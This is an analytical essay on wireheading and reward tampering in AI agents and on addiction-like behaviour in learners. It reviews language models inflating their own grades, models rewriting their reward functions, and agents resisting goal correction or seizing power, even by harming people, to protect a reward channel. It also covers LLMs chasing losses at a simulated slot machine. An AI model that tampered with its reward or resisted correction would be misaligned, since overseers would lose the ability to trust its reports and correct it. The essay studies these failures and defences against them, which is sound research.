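Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent that learns its goal from rewards can never distinguish a reward, which is a message about the world, from what that message refers to. The agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

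In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the camera and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two theories fit everything the agent has observed. One is that its reward is the number on the box, and the other is that its reward is the number the camera records.

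The agent can test these theories by holding a card that reads "1" in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent expects to run for another 1,000 days, and it gives the camera theory a probability of only 1%. The agent would lose at most one day's reward, or 0.6, by trying the card. If the camera theory is right, the card adds 0.4 a day, so the expected gain is about 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 4. The experiment is therefore worthwhile, and it will succeed because the program passes on whatever the camera sees.

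The argument that an agent would seize its own reward signal is strong for agents that plan far ahead to maximise reward. It applies even when the proxy is perfect, so better measurement of what people want wouldn't help. But it assumes that the agent aims to maximise reward and is unsure only about what produces it. Training may instead give a model habits or goals that earned reward, without making reward itself a goal.

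The interviewer asked why developers couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that nobody has a clear way to turn a sentence into a program that acts on it. Language models now routinely act on such sentences, but developers train them to do so partly with rewards, which brings back some of the ambiguity.

### The dominance lemma

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, set out conditions under which tampering is always the best choice. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step into the future multiplies a reward's value by γ, which is less than 1. They make three assumptions:

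- A tampering action earns an average reward of 1, whatever state the world is in.
- The agent can take this action in every state.
- Actions that affect the reward only by changing the world earn at most r on average, where r is less than 1.

The lemma states that tampering is then strictly better than any honest action in every state. The proof takes a few lines. An agent that tampers forever earns

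1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ),

which is the highest total possible. An agent that takes an honest action now earns at most r, and from the next step onwards it can earn at most γ/(1 − γ), even if it tampers from then on. The advantage of tampering at once is therefore at least

1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r,

which is greater than zero. For example, if γ is 0.9 and r is 0.8, immediate tampering is worth 10 and delaying it by one step is worth at most 9.8.

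The second assumption is the most doubtful, because it means that tampering never has bad consequences. Suppose instead that people permanently shut down any agent they catch. With the same numbers, honest work forever is worth 8, and tampering is worth less than that if the chance of getting caught is more than about 3% per step. Monitoring can therefore deter even an agent that cares only about reward. But a stronger agent may be better at escaping notice, and the lemma applies again once it can tamper safely.

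### Language models that set their own grades

To test the prediction, Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. ROUGE, a standard measure, scored each summary by how much wording it shared with a reference summary.

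The researchers trained the models under three conditions. In the first, the reward was the true score and the model didn't grade itself. In the second, the model graded its own answer, but the reward was still the true score. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, peaked at about 0.92 on summaries when Llama's grades set the reward, and was about 0.55 when they didn't. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grades set the reward, and close to zero or negative when they didn't.

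The second and third conditions used identical prompts, so the extra inflation must come from letting grades control the reward. Some of it may reflect worse summaries rather than higher grades. The 0.55 is also hard to interpret as simple overconfidence, because a good summary can score poorly on ROUGE by using different words from the reference, and nothing in the second condition rewarded the model for grading itself accurately.

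Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat honest work and tampering as two sources of reward that add together. That explanation doesn't fit the third condition, where correct answers earned nothing extra. A simpler explanation is that the model could already do arithmetic and nothing trained it to stop.

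This experiment is good evidence that training will push a model towards tampering when tampering is easy and increases reward. It doesn't show that either model planned to seize its reward. The researchers had given the models control over their reward, and training reinforced whatever came before a high reward, including writing a high grade.

Other evidence comes closer to deliberate tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. They did so in fewer than 1% of attempts, but neither retraining them against cheating nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. According to the review, models are clearly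 capable of this, and the main uncertainty is whether they would do it outside such artificial conditions.

### Why a world-directed agent would refuse

The opposing argument is that an agent considering a change to itself has to predict the results and judge them by its current objective. Yudkowsky's example, which Yampolskiy quotes, is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die and can foresee that the pill would make him more likely to kill them, so he refuses it, no matter how satisfied he would be afterwards.

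Omohundro (2008) gives the example of a chess robot that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to maximise the count, it can increase the count without winning, which Omohundro compares to a rat pressing its lever or an alcoholic taking a drink. If its goal is to win games, it will see that it would win fewer if it spent its time increasing the count. Omohundro therefore expects almost all self-improving systems to protect both their utility functions and whatever measures their utility.

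An agent might try to fool itself by altering its sensors instead. Daniel Dewey, another researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, replies that the agent's history would contain evidence of the alteration. A well-designed utility function would then treat the altered readings as unreliable, so the agent would gain nothing from them.

### Tyler's prime counter under two designs

In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler imagines a machine whose designers want it to find as many prime numbers as possible, with a counter that records how many it has found. The machine's behaviour depends on whether its utility function refers to the primes it has found or to the number on the counter.

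In the first design, utility is the number in the counter. Suppose the machine finds a million primes a second and the counter can hold numbers up to about 1.8 × 10^19. The machine would need about 585,000 years to reach that maximum by finding primes, but it can write the maximum directly in a fraction of a second, so it does that and never tests another candidate.

In the second design, utility is the number of primes the machine has found. If it keeps searching for another year, it will find about 32 trillion more. If it writes the highest number into the counter and stops searching, it will find no more, so it leaves the counter alone. If it relies on the counter to plan its work, it also has a reason to stop anyone else from corrupting the number.

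The two machines may be equally intelligent, but greater optimising strength can cause wireheading in the first and prevent it in the second because their objectives differ. A stronger optimiser with the first design is more likely to find a way to alter the counter, while one with the second design is better at foreseeing that altering it would be pointless.

According to Tyler, a superintelligence can avoid wireheading only if it judges changes to its goals by its current goals, and if those goals accurately describe what it is supposed to bring about. He thinks the second requirement causes most of the problems. Even if the goal is only to find prime numbers, the designers have to define "found". If a prime counts as found when the machine adds it to a list, the machine can fill the list with untested numbers. If a prime counts as found when it passes a test, the machine can test the number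 2 over and over.

Mathematicians can define primes exactly, so careful designers could close these gaps. Most goals are harder to define. In another of Tyler's examples, people tell a machine to cool the planet by minimising the readings on a set of thermometers, and it puts the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. Preventing this would require the machine to understand what temperature is and how thermometers measure it.

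### Yampolskiy's doubts

Yampolskiy accepts that most experts expect a sufficiently advanced agent to refuse to wirehead, but he regards the problem as unsolved. His main objection is to the thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. It assumes that Gandhi knows exactly what the pill will do, whereas Yampolskiy argues that a real agent could never perfectly predict the effects of changing itself. Even if its predictions were right 99% of the time, a machine that makes trillions of decisions a second would make a harmful change almost at once.

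His figures exaggerate the problem, because hardly any of those decisions would be about changing the agent's goals. An agent could also test a change on a copy of itself first, or make fewer changes. But errors accumulate, so an agent would need an error rate of about one in 10 million to have a 90% chance of making a million changes without a mistake. The argument for refusing is therefore most convincing for an agent that rarely rewrites itself and checks its work carefully.

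Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understands its own design may realise that its real purpose is to fulfil goals in general, and so switch to easier ones. This is less convincing, because although the second prime machine might well discover that counting even numbers would be easier, its present goal gives it no reason to switch. His other evidence is that people who are devoted to a cause seem less likely to take drugs. Even if this is true, the many other differences between people could explain it.

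### A wirehead can still be dangerous

A machine that seizes its reward signal might be useless without being safe, because even with maximum reward today, it has to secure its reward for tomorrow. Tyler points out that heroin addicts still need money, and that some commit crimes to get it.

Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion. They extend their model so that the environment can alter or delete the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best possible reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can get full reward from the delusion box for as long as its code remains intact. The goal-seeking agent may first look for a safe place to use the box, and could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

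The incentive can be large. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that someone will repair the prime machine's counter, full reward will last about 1,000 days on average. Reducing the chance to 1 in 100,000 would extend that to about 100,000 days. Yampolskiy lists killing people to protect the reward channel as one possible result. He also mentions a machine that converts ever more matter into computer memory to store a larger number, as the first prime machine might do if its counter had no upper limit.

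The danger from a wirehead would depend on how far ahead it plans. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to prepare for the future, but if an agent plans years ahead and is strong enough to resist the people who might interrupt it, it has the same reasons as any other strong optimiser to gain power over them.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) compare several defences meant to remove the incentive to tamper. One, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs, is to build the argument about Gandhi into the agent. Before each action, the agent imagines possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function, even those in which that function has changed.

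In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area times one setting, plus the number of rocks there times another. Each setting is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by stepping on a particular square. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both to +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds. An agent that judges possible futures by its current settings would gain nothing from flipping them.

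The defence fails in three ways. First, the agent can leave the reward function alone and give it false information. In a second version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its own camera, and the unaltered function counts them as real diamonds.

Second, changing the reward function may be useful for other reasons. If other people or machines can read the function, an agent might add a desire for revenge to deter attackers, an exception Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions.

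Third, the method protects whatever function the agent happens to have, including a wrong one.

### Defining utility over a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard (2011) tried to solve the problem of false information. He proposes that an agent should first learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculate its utility from the state of the world in that model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges how happy they are from what he believes about them, and he has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

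His main example is an agent that earns 1 point whenever it correctly guesses the value of a hidden variable. It can work out the value from two observations, but it can also overwrite those observations with any values. The hidden variable follows a pattern, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. If the agent looked at fake observations for 100 steps, there would be a 63% chance that it would miss at least one disturbance. Its guesses would become less reliable, so it leaves its observations alone.

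Hibbard says he shows this only by example and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The designers also have to write the goal before they know what the agent's model will look like. If they want the agent to keep John Smith healthy, for instance, their description has to match the parts of the model that represent John Smith and his health. If it matches nothing, the agent fails, and if it matches the wrong thing, the agent will pursue that instead.

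Everitt and colleagues add that the model may change. For example, one version might record 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while a later version records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9) because it lists the possibilities in the opposite order. A reward function written for the first version would then encourage the opposite of the intended behaviour. An agent could also exploit any belief that the reward function misreads.

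An agent whose goal depends on people's wishes can also increase its reward by changing the people. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator. He proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so that an agent gains nothing by making future people easier to please. But if the agent always uses today's values, it will also ignore what people later learn.

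### Treating reward as evidence

A designer may not be able to write down a utility function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that starts with several possible utility functions and treats each reward as evidence about which one is right.

This isn't enough by itself, because the agent can fake the evidence. In one example, a chess-playing agent is unsure whether it should win or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the correct theory, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a theory under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and makes its sensor report a reward of 1, only the second theory fits the evidence. The agent would then be certain that losing is worth 1, so it prefers this plan to the neutral position.

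Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only actions that pass a consistency test. For every state an action might lead to, the agent must expect to observe each reward exactly as often as its beliefs about utility imply. In the chess example, those beliefs give a reward of 1 after a loss a probability of only 1/3, but with the altered sensor the agent is certain to see it. The plan fails the test. Losing honestly is worth

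(2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3,

so the agent prefers the neutral position. The general theorem states that, among permitted actions, the agent's calculation reduces to expected utility under its present beliefs. It can still learn from the reward it then receives, but it can't expect to gain by steering the evidence in a particular direction.

In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the maximum reward of 3. A new type of agent chose only from permitted actions, and under most settings all of those actions left the sensor working normally.

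The theorem covers only one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences for later work. It also requires the agent's two sets of beliefs, about observed rewards and about utility, to agree exactly whenever the sensor is working. Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating them in situations where the designers know the sensor is working. Some faults still pass the test. A sensor stuck at 0 would pass in the neutral position, because both theories predict a reward of 0 there. The theorem shows that the agent has no incentive to tamper, but it doesn't rule out accidents or tampering by someone else.

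### Keeping the grader out of reach

The simplest defence is to put the reward where the agent can't alter it. Lenat did this with Eurisko by separating its scoring code from the code it could rewrite. Africa and Ting's second condition did the same for language models and removed most of the inflation on film reviews.

This works if the agent is too weak to break through the barrier or has no other reason to influence its grades. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate a grade that doesn't affect its reward, because people may use the grade to decide whether to release the model. Tyler doubts that designers can keep a superintelligence away from its own utility function. He also rejects making the agent feel revulsion at the thought of changing its goals, since it could hire someone else to make the change.

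Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents become more capable, so they try to remove the incentive to tamper instead. But the two approaches can work together. An agent with little to gain from tampering will put less effort into getting past a barrier, and a barrier gives people more time to notice if the incentive remains.

### When the protected goal is the wrong one

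An agent that protects its goal from corruption may also resist attempts to correct that goal. Suppose the courier software's goal is to deliver as many parcels on time as possible, and the owner wants to add a rule that gives drivers a lunch break. The software predicts that the rule will reduce on-time deliveries from ten a day to nine. Judged by its current goal, this is as bad as a rival delaying one parcel a day through sabotage. The software therefore resists its owner for the same reason it refused counterfeit deliveries.

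In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a detail of the agent's design determines whether it avoids correction. The agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and a user on the grid corrects it if the agent passes by. Everitt and colleagues compare two agents that both judge plans by their current reward function. The first takes into account that a new function would change its later actions, so it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. The second plans as if its current function will never change, so it has no incentive to avoid the user. It walks past, receives the correction, and collects diamonds as intended.

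The second agent accepts correction because it doesn't protect its goal at all, so it would also let a stranger or an accident change its settings. It has no reason to seek out the user, and it may waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area before the correction and removing them afterwards. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protecting the goal from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

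A third kind of agent treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed goal, which is what the user really intends. If it trusts the user, it goes to them for corrections as soon as possible, and it would ignore a source it didn't trust. This looks like the best of the three because the agent can tell its owner from a saboteur, but the designers have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user intends. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It might also try to learn faster by unacceptable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

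Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the last two, so that the agent learns what the user intends but doesn't resist changes to how it learns. People can then replace the learning process if it goes wrong. This is a design principle, and they left the practical algorithms for later work.

Developers may also choose between these agents without realising it when they choose a training method. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two common methods. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions an agent will actually take next, may produce agents that take changes to their goals into account and so resist them. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will always take the best action available, may produce agents that ignore such changes.

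## Addiction-like behaviour that comes from faulty learning and choice

A machine that takes control of its reward signal does extremely well by its own objective. Other agents show addiction-like behaviour while doing badly by theirs, because they have learned the wrong values or keep making choices that defeat their purpose. For example, a gambler who wants to be rich but bets until he is broke optimises wealth very poorly. Stronger optimisation might correct failures like his.

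### Redish's model of a drug that learning can't predict

Many learning programs keep an estimate of how much reward to expect in each situation. They raise the estimate when the reward is larger than expected and lower it when the reward is smaller. The difference between the actual and expected reward is the prediction error. Once the estimate is right, the error is zero and learning stops.

Animals seem to learn in a similar way, with the brain chemical dopamine carrying the error. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) describes how dopamine neurons fire strongly when food arrives unexpectedly and hardly respond when it arrives as expected. If expected food doesn't arrive, they fire less than usual.

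Cocaine and many other drugs raise dopamine directly. The neuroscientist David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), worked out what this would do to a learner that treats dopamine as a prediction error. Leaving out delays and later rewards, the error after a dose is

δ = max(R − V + D, D),

where R is the ordinary reward the drug provides, V is the agent's current estimate, and D is the extra dopamine. An ordinary reward has no drug term, so its error is just R − V. Each time, the agent multiplies the error by a learning rate and adds the result to its estimate.

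Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, and one lever gives an ordinary reward of 10. The first press produces an error of 10 and raises the estimate from 0 to 1. The next error is 9, which raises the estimate to 1.9, and the estimate keeps rising by smaller amounts until it levels off at 10. Another lever gives a drug with the same ordinary reward and a drug term of 1. Its error never falls below 1, so every dose adds at least 0.1 to the estimate.

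| Number of rewards | Estimate for ordinary reward | Estimate for drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 107.7 |

After 73 doses, the agent values the drug more than a lever that gives 15 units of reward. If it then chooses the drug over the lever, it gets 5 fewer units each time. This is a failure by the agent's own standard, because its learning is supposed to find the largest reward.

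In Redish's simulations, the drug term was a fortieth of the ordinary reward, but agents still chose the drug more often as they gained experience. They also became less sensitive to its cost. When the cost rose, their use of ordinary rewards fell about twice as steeply as their use of the drug. Agents could still choose an alternative reward over the drug if it was large enough, which may explain why some treatment programmes succeed by offering people vouchers for staying off cocaine.

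The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy had earlier proposed a theory of "rational addiction", in which each dose makes later doses more valuable and the user correctly maximises utility over time. Redish instead regarded addiction as a mistake made by a learning system that works well for ordinary rewards. He thought it "highly unlikely" that values would grow without limit. In one variant of his model, each dose reduces the effect of dopamine by 1%. The guaranteed increases in the example would then total at most 10, however many doses the agent took. Simulated agents still behaved much as before.

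### Tests on animals

The model predicts that a drug will keep triggering dopamine even when the animal expects the drug. This seems right for cocaine. Keiflin and Janak report that the dopamine response to food fades as an animal learns to expect it, while the response to cocaine persists.

Other predictions have done less well. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then comes on together with the tone, the rat learns little about the light because it already expects the food. Psychologists call this blocking. A drug that always produces a prediction error should prevent blocking, but in 2007 Panlilio and colleagues found that it occurred with cocaine too.

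Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, tested for blocking again, this time with nicotine. They argued that nicotine, unlike cocaine, strengthens the dopamine bursts that signal a prediction error, although Keiflin and Janak cite a study in which cocaine also increased these bursts in awake rats. They trained 134 rats with food or nicotine, then let them press a lever that switched on the newer of two cues. With food, that lever received 69% of presses if no older cue had already predicted the food, and 59% if one had. With nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%, so they found no blocking.

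But neither group of nicotine rats had clearly learned anything about the newer cue, so there was little learning to block. The seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue made 74% of their presses in response to the newer one. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, takes this as support for his model in the minority of animals that overvalue a drug. The result does give some support, but seven rats is a very small sample.

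He also describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues that contradicted his model. Rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, and the researchers then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under the model, even small doses should have made the remaining lever more valuable, but the rats' behaviour didn't fit this.

Rats will press a lever more times for cocaine than for water sweetened with saccharin, yet most choose the sweet water when they can have either. Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems, which value cocaine differently. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* offers a simpler explanation, which is that cocaine is a stimulant and makes rats press the lever more, whatever the reward. When researchers added a ten-minute wait after each reward, the rats' effort for cocaine fell to about the level for sweet water.

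It is therefore doubtful that the model describes how most rats behave. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revises it by adding a reward threshold that rises with long use, partly to deal with blocking. The mathematics is still sound, so a program whose prediction error never reaches zero will overvalue whatever keeps producing the error.

### Persistent errors without a drug

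A prediction error can persist without a drug or anything else interfering with the error signal. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* describes a simulated agent with a simplified representation of its situation, formed while it followed a policy of not resisting temptation. If the agent never updates this representation, its value estimates can't match the true values, so reaching the goal still produces a large positive error after many repetitions. An artificial agent could develop the same fault if its developers froze part of its network and trained the rest.

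Gambling is harder for the 2004 model to explain, because it involves no drug. *Disordered gambling* objects that the model implies that only drugs can create addiction. Redish describes a later model in which the agent must also decide what kind of situation it is in. The agent raises the value of the current situation after a win, but after a loss it may conclude that it had been in a different situation.

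For example, a gambling machine might pay three times the stake 30% of the time and nothing otherwise, so that each £1 bet returns £0.90 on average. If a gambler decides that the machine was "hot" whenever he wins and "cold" whenever he loses, he will estimate that a hot machine returns £3 per £1 bet. More play won't correct this estimate, because he never counts a loss against the hot machine. The error comes from how he categorises the outcomes, even if his arithmetic is correct.

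### A snake with a taste for the wrong fruit

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) looked for addiction in a program that learned to play Snake. The player steers a snake around a board and earns a reward for each seed the snake eats. Each seed makes the snake one square longer, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall or itself. The researchers added a "drug" fruit that gives k times the reward of a seed but lengthens the snake by u squares, which makes it much harder to steer.

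They call the agent addicted if it eats the drug for its immediate reward even though the resulting position is worse. Let r be the reward for a seed, γ the factor by which each move into the future reduces a reward's value, and V the value of the position if the snake leaves the drug alone. Eating the drug reduces this value to V/l, where l is greater than 1. The agent prefers the drug if

kr + γV/l > r + γV,

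which gives the alternative move credit for an ordinary seed. On an n-by-n board, a snake with a starting length of L₀ can eat at most n² − L₀ seeds, so V is at most r(n² − L₀). The agent is therefore certain to prefer the drug if

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀.

The researchers used an 8-by-8 board, a starting length of 4 and a γ of 0.9. In one experiment they set k to 6 and u to 8. These settings don't satisfy the condition, although the researchers reported that they did, because the left side is 5/0.9, or about 5.6, and the right side is 60. Satisfying it would require k to be more than 55. The paper also requires u to be greater than k, so a single fruit would then fill nearly the whole board.

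The condition is sufficient for addiction, but an agent could also become addicted without meeting it. The experiment can't confirm the theory, and its results were also weak. Agents scored best when the drug gave no reward and added no length. With an active drug, whether k was 1.5 or 6, they settled into worse play and didn't reach the best strategy within 22,000 rounds of training. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference wasn't significant. Some of the fall in scores may reflect a harder game, since a snake that touched the drug by accident grew by 4 or 8 squares.

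### Addicted or misdirected

Unlike a drug in the 2004 model, the drug fruit gives an ordinary reward that the agent can learn to predict, so the prediction error can shrink to zero. The agent may then value the fruit correctly and eat it because that is the right choice under the reward function.

A seed was worth 20 points, so with k set to 6 the drug was worth 120. Suppose a snake that avoided the drug could eat a seed every five moves forever. Each move of delay reduced a reward's value by a tenth, so all those future seeds would be worth only about 32 points now. By the measure the agent was learning to maximise, it would do better to eat the drug even if it died on the next move.

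Behzadan and colleagues define the agent's objective as the total score, with no discount for delay. A perfect player would therefore stick to seeds, because filling the board with them earns 1,200 points, while a snake that ate only the drug would run out of room after seven fruits and 840 points. But the researchers trained the agent to give most weight to points from the next few moves. An agent that learns to do this well is misdirected, as it would be by any other badly chosen proxy.

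One way to distinguish the two problems is to make the agent better at maximising what it was trained to maximise. An addicted agent should then give up the drug, while a misdirected one should seek it more reliably. The snakes may have had both problems. Behzadan and colleagues suspect that training left the snakes stuck in mediocre strategies that more exploration would have improved. But better exploration could also have taught them to eat more drugs.

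### Language models at a slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested six language models on a slot machine with the odds described above, which keeps 10% of each bet on average. They use "addiction-like" for behaviour that matches clinical criteria, such as chasing losses, and make no claim about craving. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. Stopping before the first bet gives the highest expected balance.

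Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it chose its own bets, from $5 to $100. The games used 32 prompts.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Total bet per game, chosen bets | Average loss per game, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $128 | $11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $82 | $7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $177 | $27 |
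| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $483 | $52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $570 | $60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $182 | $17 |

Most of the models lost roughly a tenth of what they bet, as the odds imply. Betting different amounts could not have changed that average, so their main mistake was to keep betting. With fixed bets, Llama staked only $90 a game.

Larger bets explain some of the bankruptcies, because a player can lose everything at once. But when the researchers set the same maximum for games with fixed bets and games where the model chose its bets, three of the models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average. With a $70 maximum, Gemini placed at least one bet in every game. It went bankrupt in 20% of games when it had to bet the maximum and in 62% when it could bet less. Its bets were smaller when it could choose, but it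 played about twice as many rounds.

### Betting again after a loss

To find out which freedom caused the trouble, Lee and colleagues gave Llama one more at a time:

- When every bet was $70, it went bankrupt in 2% of games.
- When it picked a stake of up to $70 once and had to keep it, it went bankrupt in 5%.
- When it could change the stake every round, it went bankrupt in 85%.
- When it could also bet up to $100, it went bankrupt in 80%.

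With a fixed $70 stake, Llama bet again after its first loss only 18% of the time. When it could change the stake, it always bet again, and it played about 16 rounds instead of one. Its average bet fell from $68 to $31, and it went bankrupt through a long series of moderate bets.

Across the six models, the share of the balance staked rose by 58% after a single loss when the models could choose their bets. With fixed bets, it rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk. Five of the six models also wrote more about winning back losses in their reasoning when they could choose their bets.

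Lee and colleagues checked whether the models were just imitating gamblers by adding a worked example to the prompt, showing either a cautious player or one who kept raising the stakes. Of the three models they accessed through companies' interfaces, only Gemini clearly responded, going bankrupt in 52% of games after the reckless example and 21% after the cautious one. An error in the examples, which made the reckless player look more successful than he was, may partly explain even this difference.

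### Goals that keep moving

In a second task, the models could leave with their money or choose among three losing investments with different levels of risk. Prompts that told a model to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 16% to 50%, while Gemma's barely changed.

A target can make gambling a sensible choice. A model with $100 and a target of $200 is certain to miss the target if it stops, but may reach it by betting. Its expected balance can't rise above $100, so its chance of reaching $200 is at most 50%. If it plays until it reaches the target or loses everything, it will therefore go bankrupt at least half the time, even if it plays perfectly. Riskier investments can also be the better choice, because a player who needs fewer bets to reach the target loses less to the house on average. These models chose the riskiest investment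 more often when they had a target.

Some of the bankruptcies may therefore come from competent pursuit of a bad goal. But a player with a target should stop on reaching it, and the models often raised theirs during play. They did this in 25% to 37% of games with the goal-setting prompts and almost never without them, counting only targets they stated outright. In one game, GPT-4o-mini doubled its money to $200 and then set a new target of at least $500.

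A model that keeps raising its target is in effect trying to make as much money as possible, whatever amount it first set as enough. Making the model better at reaching each target wouldn't stop this runaway pursuit of one quantity. The model needs to keep to a limit it has already set.

### What instructions could and couldn't fix

Telling the models to maximise their final balance didn't narrow the gap between fixed and chosen bets. This may be because the instruction is ambiguous. A model might interpret it as aiming for the highest possible balance, which favours betting, rather than the highest balance on average.

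Telling the models to maximise expected value worked much better. In tests on five of the models with a maximum bet of $70, this instruction cut the average gap in bankruptcy rates from 22 percentage points to 8. When the models could choose their bets, Gemini's bankruptcies fell from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to zero, and Llama's from 82% to 47%. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in these tests, with or without the instruction.

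This improvement could come from better optimisation or from obedience, because the instruction also told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. A model could follow that advice without calculating anything. Llama still went bankrupt in nearly half its games, even after being told the best choice.

Merely stating the odds helped less. Prompts that gave both the payout and the chance of winning contained everything needed to calculate the 10% loss. In the four models that Lee and colleagues compared, these prompts led to 5 to 8 percentage points fewer bankruptcies than other prompts with the same number of added instructions.

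They also looked inside Llama and Gemma for patterns of activity linked to aggressive betting. One pattern weakly predicted how much of its balance a model would bet, but strengthening it didn't change the bets. They built another by comparing a model's boldest rounds with its most cautious ones. Adding this pattern raised the bets, and removing it lowered them. A developer who finds a pattern that predicts reckless behaviour may therefore be unable to correct the behaviour by changing that pattern.

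All six models are small or inexpensive versions from 2024 or 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt far more often than the much weaker Gemma, so greater capability didn't always mean fewer bankruptcies. The study can't show whether newer models would act on the odds of a slot machine after a run of losses. Agents that can now finish long freelance projects could probably calculate those odds easily, but some of the models in the study had the odds too.

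### When stronger optimisation would help

If an agent has the right objective and enough information but chooses badly, stronger optimisation should fix the failure. For example, a rat that has pressed a lever for cheese many times will keep pressing it out of habit, even after researchers have made cheese disgusting to it. Redish explains that a habit stores only the fact that pressing is good, whereas a rat that plans will think of the cheese and stop. Likewise, an agent that wanted the highest average balance and calculated the expected result before each bet would leave the slot machine alone.

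Impatience is a harder case. People and animals tend to value a reward in proportion to 1/(1 + cd), where d is the delay and c measures impatience. Suppose c is 1 per day, and someone can have £10 on one day or £15 the day after. Ten days before the £10 is available, the two options are worth £0.91 and £1.25 to him, so he plans to wait for the £15. On the day it becomes available, they are worth £10 and £7.50, so he takes the £10. A better planner can foresee this and commit himself in advance, for instance by asking a friend to hold the money. But on the day, the same skill could help him persuade his friend to hand it over.

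More effort makes things worse if the learning signal is faulty. In the 2004 model, extra training means extra doses, and each dose raises the drug's value further. Planning doesn't necessarily help either. As Redish points out, someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs is making a plan, not acting out of habit, but the plan serves a value that his learning has inflated. Developers would have to repair the error signal or have the agent check its estimates against the rewards it receives. In the example with the levers, a record of past rewards would show that the drug gives a reward of 10 and the alternative gives 15.

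Stronger optimisation can't fix addiction-like behaviour in an agent whose reward function favours the drug, as the snake's probably did. A snake that optimised better would find the fruit sooner and eat more of it. Before trying to make an agent like this more capable, its developers would need to find out whether it is failing at its objective or has the wrong one, which may not be clear from its behaviour.

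## Designs that limit how hard an agent optimises

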